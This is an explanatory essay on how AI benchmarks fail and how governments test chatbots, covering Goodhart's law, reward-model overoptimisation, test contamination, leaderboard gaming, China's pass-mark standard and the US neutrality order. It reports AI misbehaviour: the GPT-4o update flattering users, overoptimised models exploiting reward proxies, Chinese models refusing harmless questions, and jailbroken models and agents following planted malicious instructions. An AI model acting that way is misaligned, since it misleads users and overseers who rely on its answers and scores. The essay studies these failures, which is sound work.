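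An agency could also act on that judgement without influencing training. *I-CALM* (2026) studies prompts that state the rewards and penalties to a model that has already been trained. Any buyer could write such a prompt, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it would not affect many models, so an agency would have to try it on its own questions first.

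## What happens when developers optimise for the score

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For a benchmark, the regularity is the link between a model's score and its quality in use. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways such a link can break.

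### Four ways the link breaks

Every score contains some luck, so choosing the model with the highest score also selects for good luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional failure. Suppose a developer has many checkpoints whose true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and tests each on 1,000 unrelated questions. At scores near 90%, chance adds a standard error of 0.95 points. If true accuracy and chance error both follow a bell curve, a checkpoint's expected true lead over the average is its measured lead multiplied by 1² / (1² + 0.95²), or about 0.53. A checkpoint that scores 3 points above the average is probably only about 1.6 points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, describes this as seemingly the easiest failure to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can allow for the expected luck.

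Extremal failure occurs when a developer pushes a model outside the range in which people observed the link between score and quality. Suppose ordinary answers about welfare benefits are usually better when they mention more rules. A marking scheme that counts rules will work well until a developer trains a model to fill ten pages with them, producing answers unlike any the scheme's designers had seen.

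A causal failure comes from changing something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, which makes their results on one test a worse predictor of their results on another. A developer can do the same by training a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions. The model gets better at eliminating unlikely options, so its score on a law test rises even though its legal knowledge hasn't improved.

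Adversarial failure happens when people whose goals differ from the measurer's work around the measure. The usual example, which may not be true, is that British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people started breeding them. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, on a public leaderboard called Chatbot Arena, where it came second. The downloadable version later came 32nd. Volkswagen's software for detecting emissions tests was a criminal example of adversarial failure.

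A single developer can run into all four at once. The statistical correction for luck helps only with regressional failure.

### How quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a developer can optimise a model against a proxy for quality before true quality falls. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised models from the GPT-3 family to score well on the smaller reward models, and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

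They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases, d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and true quality starts at zero:

best of n: quality = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes how quickly quality rises at first, and b how quickly the proxy's errors take over. Both depend on the method, and on the size and training data of the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, best-of-n sampling gives these values:

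| Distance d | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0 | −2.4 |

On a graph this is an arch. It climbs steeply, peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and falls back to zero when d is 10, where the answers are no better than they were before any optimisation. Beyond that they are worse. Stopping when d is 3 gives up only a sixth of the possible gain. But the developer sees the proxy score, which can keep rising after true quality has started to fall.

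These constants are only for illustration. For best-of-n sampling, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching a d of 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each request. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers, a d of about 3.2, and saw quality peak and then decline within that range.

For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at about 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4.

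Larger reward models and more preference data led to better true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models barely improved on chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation because it was better to begin with, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalising that distance worked like stopping the optimisation early. It did not measurably improve true quality at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

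A developer therefore needs to know when to stop optimising for a proxy, and cannot learn this from the proxy. A government test could help if developers used it only to check models they had trained without optimising for it. Once they use its scores to choose between dozens of checkpoints, the test becomes another proxy.

The experiment leaves out two problems that would matter to a government. It used a reward model as its "truth", so it does not capture any difference between what people prefer and what is good for them. The models were also too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and the researchers expected that their curves might not hold for models that could.

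Later work found the same pattern when developers skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods. With GPT-4 judging the answers, the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic alternative. Answer length is an obvious way to exploit a judge, so the researchers also tried correcting for it. The correction did not cure overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

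Optimising for a score does not always reduce quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. If such errors are fairly common, the highest scores may come mainly from them, and pursuing those scores can reduce quality. An official would struggle to tell which form applies, because a sample of ordinary answers may contain no extreme errors.

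### Scores that rise faster than ability

Leaked questions are the simplest cause of an inflated score. A model that can answer 60% of questions will score about 68% if it has memorised a fifth of the test (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6). Developers try to prevent this by searching their training data for passages that match test questions, but these searches miss reworded questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions, and it scored about as well as the far more capable GPT-4 on several popular benchmarks.

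To measure how much contamination had affected existing models' scores, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems that match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and that several model families did worse at almost every size. Models that were better at reproducing the old problems tended to fall further. However, the leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the models that fell most could solve many of the new problems.

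Contamination had therefore inflated some scores by several points, but it did not explain most of the models' performance. The comparison also depends on the quality of both tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found 42% of GSM8K's questions invalid, compared with 2% for the mathematics part of MMLU. If a new edition has fewer faulty questions than the old one, scores will change for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

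### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena's questions change every day, so a developer cannot simply memorise them. Users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

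To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is within each score's margin of roughly 20 points, but a company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. These tests with real models are better evidence than the paper's simulation of testing many versions, which puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

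Private testing also gave companies more data to train on, because each version they entered received its own share of users' requests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. They also tested the effect of training on Arena data, raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% while keeping the amount of training fixed. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks, so a buyer who took the ArenaHard result as a sign of general quality would have been misled.

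Most of the researchers who led this work were at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and also that they began the work after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. The experiment with identical copies does not depend on their motives, and anyone allowed to submit two copies could repeat it.

### When an index goes private

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, doubled the weight of private tests in its Intelligence Index to 40%, saying it wanted to make gaming harder. On 27 October, it announced version 5, which bases 60% of the index on tests with private questions or withheld answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had been 3 points behind the leader in the previous version and was now 12 behind. Moonshot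 had not yet released the model's weights, and the best models with released weights were 26 points behind.

IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, argues that the change squeezed out points that developers had gained by optimising for public questions. That would be striking evidence of gaming, but the individual tests do not support it well. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which sets out the company's methods, marks each test as private or not, so the gaps can be compared:

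| Test | Private? | Best model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (expert knowledge and reasoning) | No | 68% | 37% | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | No | 63% | 34% | 29 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | Yes | 72% | 45% | 27 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | Yes | 46% | 25.5% | 20.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks) | No | 67% | 67% | 0 |

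The two widest gaps are on tests that are not private. Kimi leads another public test, which could be due to gaming or to the model being good at that kind of work. The company changed the subjects, difficulty and secrecy of its tests together, so nobody can tell how much each change affected the results. Its announcement reports the wider gap but does not attribute it to gaming.

A cleaner check would compare the same model on public and private questions of equal difficulty. Artificial Analysis has made this possible for AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and hallucination, by publishing a set of questions on which models currently score about as well as they do on the private set. If a later model did far better on the public set than on the private one, its developer would need to explain the gap.

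### The GPT-4o update

A model can also get worse while its test results look good, without anyone trying to cheat. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

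The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer is right and sometimes because it agrees with them, so training on these ratings can make a model more accurate or more likely to agree with users.

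Before the release, the update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company's release process had no test for sycophancy, so it had no measurement of the problem to weigh against the good results, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision, and said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

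This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward. But a typical government benchmark probably would not have helped. A test of chemistry or reasoning would have missed the problem, as OpenAI's own tests did, and a survey of users might have made the update look like an improvement.

### When training for a test is real improvement

Training for a test can make a model more useful. If a tax authority tests models on tax questions, and a developer responds by writing 10,000 varied tax problems with correct solutions and training its model on them, the model will probably become more useful to taxpayers. The early part of Gao and colleagues' curve shows a real gain, and carmakers who knew exactly how the crash test worked still built cars in which fewer drivers died.

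The best evidence for this view comes from image recognition. Researchers had competed for years on ImageNet, a public benchmark in which software identifies what is in a photo, and many suspected that they had fitted their methods to its test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and improvements on the old images corresponded to larger improvements on the new ones. The researchers concluded that the drop came from slightly harder images, not from years of competition on the same test.

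Those models were trained on images separate from the test set. A language model is trained on much of the internet, which may include the test questions, so the result is only partly reassuring. It does show that progress on a public test can be real even when the test is heavily used.

A government could measure how much of a gain carries over to new questions by keeping a matched set in reserve. If a model scores 70% on both sets and its successor scores 85% on the known test but 76% on the reserve, then 6 of the 15 points carried over to new questions of the same kind. It is harder to establish whether they also carry over to the questions people actually ask. This matters because the ArenaHard training helped with new requests of the kind Arena users make but did little for anything else.

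### What each defence stops

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from memorising them, but developers can still train for the subject and the format. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and topics popular on a leaderboard, even when its users supply the questions. Questions can also leak during testing. On Chatbot Arena, developers who serve their own models can collect every request those models receive, and Singh and colleagues found that entering three versions instead of one raised a developer's share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. A government could forbid developers by contract to keep its questions, but it would have trouble checking whether they complied.

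*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2024) argues that one model family may seem better than another only because its developer trained it more on the kind of task in the test. It proposes training all the models on the same relevant examples before testing them. This removes much of the advantage of earlier practice, but the tester needs to be able to train each model, which companies with closed models may not allow. The scores also measure the models after this extra training, while a buyer gets the model as sold.

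**Replacement of items.** New questions limit how long a leak is useful. Gao and colleagues give a formula for something similar in training, where a developer replaces the reward model with one trained on fresh judgements. If the developer covers the same total distance in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, then:

quality = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and a distance of 4, true quality is about 1.2 with a single reward model and 4 with four in succession. The formula assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages. But it suggests why a fixed target does more damage than one that testers keep correcting. The benefit comes from examining what current models do, so a testing body that only wrote more questions from its old template would gain much less.

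Replacement can also bias a test. For its physics test, Artificial Analysis took 70 questions and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. The remaining 40 separate the leaders better, but a model outside those seven may have failed some of the dropped questions, and those failures no longer count against it. This does little harm in a ranking of the best models, but the easy questions may matter most in a test of whether a model is good enough for routine work.

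Singh and colleagues propose a published limit on how many versions of a model a developer can submit, such as three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores. On a test of 1,000 unrelated questions, with scores near 90% and new questions for each attempt, luck alone would raise the best score among 27 identical models by about 1.9 points on average, and the best among three by about 0.8. The ban does more than the limit to keep reported results honest, because readers who can see all 27 results can allow for the number of attempts. In a voluntary scheme, however, the ban may also deter some companies from entering.

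Neither rule affects what a developer does inside the company. It can build its own imitation of the test, try 500 checkpoints on it, and submit only the highest scorer. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. A limit also doesn't stop a developer from submitting a special version made for the test, which the tester can detect only by buying the public product and running the same questions on it.

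A broad set of tests makes narrow training less attractive, because a developer that trains for one test may lose points on others. Averaging nine tests also cuts the standard error to a third of a single test's, if their random errors are independent and similar in size. It does not remove an error that all nine share, such as rewarding confident guesses or using only English. Manheim and Garrabrant note that optimising several measures leads to similar failures, and OpenAI released the flawed GPT-4o update despite running many tests.

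Averaging several tests still gives developers a single number to optimise. Under the weights in version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, a gain of 10 points on Terminal-Bench-Science adds 1.5 points to the total, while the same gain on GDP.pdf, a test of answering questions from long documents, adds only 0.5. A developer that wants a better total will work on whichever test adds the most index points for the least effort, whatever its customers need. A government could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each test, but a good model with a 5% chance of failing any one test through bad luck would have a 37% chance of failing at least one of nine. The government would then have to allow resits, and developers could again keep trying until they got lucky.

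## China's pass mark and the question of whose answers count

China requires developers to pass a test before they offer a chatbot to the public, and they can retake it if they fail. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets the passing marks. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Much of the test concerns politics, so someone had to decide which political answers are acceptable. The US government has made similar decisions about the models it buys.

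### Thirty-one risks and three pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, and promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern harm to individuals, such as defamation or breaches of privacy. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for services such as medical information.

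The developer builds three banks of questions, and the assessor draws a random sample from each:

| What the assessor checks | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% contain none |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
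| Whether the model answers questions it should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Only the third check would catch a model that refused everything. Its question bank must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. To pass, a developer therefore has to train its model to discuss these subjects in a way that officials accept, not just to avoid politics.

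The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together. The developer needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups. With 50 questions each on subversion, separatism, terrorism and ethnic hatred, a model could fail all 200 and still score 90% on a bank of 2,000.

The standard also suggests that developers collect questions that provoke risky answers, use them in training to optimise the model, and then test it again. It does not say that the second test should use different questions, so a developer could follow this advice and contaminate its own test. The required monthly updates to the question banks would limit the contamination if the new questions were different enough.

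Other rules apply before training starts. A developer may not use a data source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", and it must filter the data it does use. An assessor then checks at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% of them must be clean.

### From self-assessment to a second attempt

The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, so companies are formally free to ignore it. The 95% and 5% marks appear only in an appendix labelled "for reference", though the 90% mark is in the main text. The standard matters because of its role in registration. Developers have had to file public-facing models with regulators before launch since 2023, according to Qian in *China’s AI Landscape*, and the standard's introduction says it supports this filing. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research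 institute in Slovakia, describes the 90% and 5% marks as conditions of approval.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 services by 31 October 2026. A further 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration for those that only call an already filed model. The notice does not include the number of services that failed, so it gives no failure rate.

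A developer first tests its model on its own question banks and applies through the regulator's local office. Officials then run their own test. The most detailed account of this stage is a Financial Times article of July 2024 by Ryan McMorrow and Tina Hu, quoted at length in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told them that a special team from the regulator came to the office and carried out the audit in a conference room. The company failed, and the reason "wasn't very clear", so its staff asked people at other companies. They passed at the second attempt after "a bit of guessing and adjusting", and the process took months.

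This account comes from one anonymous witness, who spoke more than a year before the current standard took effect. But other companies seem to have needed help too. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a new "cottage industry" of agencies that prepare chatbots for the test, much as tutors prepare students for an exam.

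When officials don't explain a failure, a developer has a harder time fixing only the questions it got wrong, and it has a reason to be more cautious than the rule requires. Language Log notes that some companies' models refuse every question about Xi Jinping. The limit on needless refusals should discourage this, but CEIAS thinks the companies probably write the harmless questions used to test it. If so, they can choose ones that are far from any sensitive subject.

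Supervision after release is looser. Qian found that the registry records families of models and mostly omits new versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. The standard has developers reassess a model themselves after an important update. The regulator also runs campaigns. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that a four-month one that began in April would check registration, safety reviews and training data.

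### What Chinese models would not answer

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They chose subjects from posts that China had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. For nearly every model they asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, the models refused at these rates:

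| Model | Year of test | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 or 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. The accuracy results are less clear. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range at about 8%.

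Some of the inaccurate answers were strange. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another, asked about internet censorship, said the government manages the internet according to law and did not mention the Great Firewall. Models sometimes refused harmless questions too. DeepSeek would not give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

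### Regulation, training data or something else

Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap in refusals between Chinese and American models on the 30 least sensitive questions. This suggests that factors other than regulation don't fully explain the overall gap. Chinese companies might have less computing power or serve customers with different tastes, but if that were the whole explanation, their models should also refuse more often on uncontroversial subjects.

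That comparison does not rule out filtered training data as the cause. China has censored its internet for decades, and the material missing from it is mainly sensitive, so a model trained on it would do worst on sensitive questions even if its developer did not know about the test. Pan and Xu's comparison of languages is more useful. If Chinese-language data were the main cause, a Chinese model should refuse far less often in English. The models did refuse less in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

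Training data clearly has some effect, because it also influences models that no Chinese official has tested. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes research in *Nature* on how Chinese state media affect language models. After the researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state, its answers were friendlier to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. They also asked commercial American models the same political questions in English and Chinese. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 84% for GPT-4o.

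The standard also requires developers to filter training data, so since 2024 this filtering has been partly an effect of regulation rather than a rival explanation. A model that has seen little about a subject would probably give vague or wrong answers, while a polite refusal looks more like the result of later training or a separate filter.

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese to five services, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, and intercepted the traffic between each service and the browser. Filtering software outside the model blocked some questions before the model could answer and removed some answers afterwards. The browser sometimes received nearly the whole answer before an error message replaced it.

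A developer that relied only on such a filter would not meet the standard as written, because the 90% mark applies to what the model produces before any other processing. A model that just reaches the mark can still give an unacceptable answer to one risky question in ten, and a service with millions of users would produce a great many of those answers. The filter deals with them. This fits a finding in the Wall Street Journal article *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025). When American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, much of the censorship disappeared, but not all of it.

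The timing also limits what Pan and Xu's study can show about the pass mark. They tested three of the four Chinese models in 2023. The standard's forerunner, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, which already listed 31 risks, dates from February 2024. The study is therefore evidence about China's censorship rules in general. ChatGLM, the one model released before the rules of August 2023 took effect, refused least, but it came from a university, which may explain the difference. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

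CEIAS tested newer models in April 2026, after the standard had taken effect. It asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, and used Claude to judge how far each answer replaced the country in question with China. On the ten most sensitive topics, 24% of English answers and 59% of Mandarin answers did so to a significant degree. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi's answer began with Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

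The limit on needless refusals does nothing about answers like that one, because Kimi did not refuse. It answered a different question.

The four companies' models also answered very differently under the same rules. In Mandarin, Kimi diverted to China in 83% of answers on those topics and DeepSeek in 75%, while Qwen did so in about 14%. A company can evidently get a model registered without making it recite official positions about every country, so the pass mark alone does not explain Kimi's answers. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, tested no foreign models for comparison, and reached the models through an intermediary that may have added its own instructions.

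Regulation very probably made Chinese models refuse more political questions, but the evidence that these particular pass marks did so is much weaker. The best evidence would be a comparison between a model that failed the official test and the version that passed, but no developer appears to have published one.

### Violence, self-harm and jailbreaks

The standard has aims that most governments share, such as keeping violence and pornography out of answers and protecting users' health. Woo reports that researchers outside China found Chinese chatbots often safer by some measures: they produced less violence and pornography and were less likely to steer people towards self-harm. But the evidence that the standard caused this is weaker than the evidence that it caused political refusals. Woo gives no figures and no comparison from before the rules. Chinese companies also train on an internet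 from which censors have already removed much of this material, which could explain some of the difference.

The Chinese models do worse at resisting deliberate misuse. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Woo that they can be easier than American chatbots to "jailbreak" in English, which means getting round their safeguards with tricks such as asking for bomb instructions for a film scene. CAISI reached a similar conclusion in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their task.

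CAISI's evaluation came out just before the standard took effect, but the standard's forerunner had been in use for a year and a half. The most likely explanation for the results is that developers improved what officials tested. The rules for the question banks specify how many questions each risk needs and which languages and media to cover, but not how many questions should use a jailbreak. The 31 risks also don't name chemical weapons or cyberattacks, although a broad category for illegal content could include them. The American developers had no legal pass mark and still made their models harder to jailbreak.

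### The American order on neutrality

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. It must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A developer may not deliberately build partisan judgements into its model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

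One example the order gives of what it opposes is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, which most people would call an error of fact. But the order also opposes models that incorporate concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, on which scholars and voters disagree. A developer that removed these concepts from its model's answers would be taking a side in that disagreement.

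The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. Under the guidance, agencies mostly ask vendors for documents. Vendors supply their acceptable use policy, a description of the model and its limits, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency that needs more can ask about training and about the vendor's own tests for bias. The guidance sets no shared test or pass mark, so each agency has to judge for itself whether a model is neutral. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks the principles, the vendor may have to pay to remove the model.

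A score for neutrality would be hard to defend. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes an attempt to measure chatbots' leanings with quizzes written for people. In one of them, the Political Compass Test, respondents rate their agreement with 62 statements on subjects from globalisation to abortion. A score in the middle does not show that a model is neutral, because the middle depends on which statements the quiz's writers chose. A model can also score as a moderate by strongly agreeing with half of the statements on each side.

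The US government has measured bias more directly in Chinese models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked for evaluations of how closely those models follow the Communist Party's positions. The State and Commerce Departments were already doing this with a standard set of questions in Chinese and English, Pakistan Today reported. Reuters' *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* cites an American government memo for the claim that each new version of the Chinese models showed more signs of censorship. In its September evaluation, CAISI found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American ones.

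That ratio is informative about DeepSeek, and it agrees with Pan and Xu's independent findings. But it combines judgements of whether an answer is inaccurate and whether it is misleading. A tester can check accuracy against the historical record, but an answer can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true, so somebody has to decide what it should have included. CAISI also looked only for Chinese narratives, so its measure cannot show that the American models are neutral. The Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as a reason not to rely on foreign AI, which gave his department an interest in the result.

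A company that fails China's test cannot legally offer its chatbot to the public, whereas one that fails to satisfy an American agency loses that agency as a customer but can still sell the same model to everyone else.

### Who may define a good answer

An elected government has a reasonable claim to set rules for its own purchases, because it spends public money and answers to voters. If officials don't decide what an official chatbot says about vaccines or voting, its unelected developer will. China's government cannot make this argument in the same form, since its citizens cannot vote it out. Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei helped draft its standard, but the people whose questions go unanswered had much less say.

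However, winning an election does not give a government authority over facts. Liu Xiaobo was not a Japanese scientist, even if a majority thinks he was. The Chinese standard blurs the distinction between fact and majority opinion by asking developers to make answers conform to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". A model that corrects a mistaken mainstream opinion does worse on the second half of that requirement.

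After an election, a new government may also reverse its predecessor's definition of neutrality. Developers would then have to retrain their models or sell different versions to different administrations, and civil servants could no longer compare scores from before and after the election.

Some kinds of unfair treatment are already illegal, and civil-rights groups want NIST to test for them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations responded to NIST's draft in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether several language models steered homebuyers by race when recommending houses. It found that the most important decisions came at the start, when the evaluators chose what to measure. A carefully run test could still miss discrimination that nobody had thought to look for.

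The groups want tests for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means giving different answers to people who differ only in a protected characteristic such as race. A tester can look for it by changing one word in a prompt. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone even though the results differ between groups. A housing assistant that chose neighbourhoods by credit score would treat two buyers with the same score identically, but could still send most Black buyers and most white buyers to different neighbourhoods.

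The groups and the administration disagree most about disparate impact. In April 2025, another of Trump's orders told agencies to give low priority to enforcing the rules against it. If a developer adjusted its housing assistant to even out the results, the alliance might be pleased, but an official applying the neutrality order might think the company had built an ideological judgement into its model. NIST cannot avoid the dispute by leaving disparate impact out of a test, because then a model that steers buyers would get the same score as one that doesn't.

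In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that benchmarks hide such choices. Every benchmark labels answers as right or wrong, or as safe or unsafe, and once enough people use it, they treat these labels as facts about the world. Their example is RealToxicityPrompts, the outdated test for offensive output, which relies on scoring software called Perspective. Perspective's scores have become the accepted definition of toxic language despite known biases. They also cite a study of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and about Western places. A model can score highly for general knowledge on such a test even if it would do badly on questions about the rest of the world.

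Chinese tests have the same problem. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes C-Eval, a widely known set of 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, including Marxism and Mao Zedong's thought. A multiple-choice test would mark a question about whether Mao was right, which has no factual answer, in the same way as a question about what he wrote, and would add both marks to the same total.

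This is a good argument against treating a score as a plain fact, but not against measuring. A developer that never publishes a test still makes the same choices when it instructs the people who rate its model's answers, but outsiders cannot see those choices to object to them. The alliance could criticise NIST's draft because NIST had published it, whereas Chinese users cannot criticise the official questions because the regulator does not publish them.

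A pluralist government could ask people with different politics to mark the same answers and publish each group's marks, rather than let one body decide. Suppose two groups of equal size judge answers about abortion. One model satisfies 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, while another satisfies 60% of both. Both models average 60%, but most people would see the second as fairer. Separate marks would let a school, a clinic and a newspaper each choose a model for themselves.

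This method is useful as a source of information but works badly as a pass mark. If both groups must be satisfied, each has a veto, and developers would probably respond with answers too cautious to help anyone. The method also should not be used for every question, because a group that denies a well-documented massacre should not be able to lower the score of a model that describes it. Officials would still have to decide which questions are matters of fact, and the Chinese government has been less willing to share that decision than any other.

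## What a score can show about reliability

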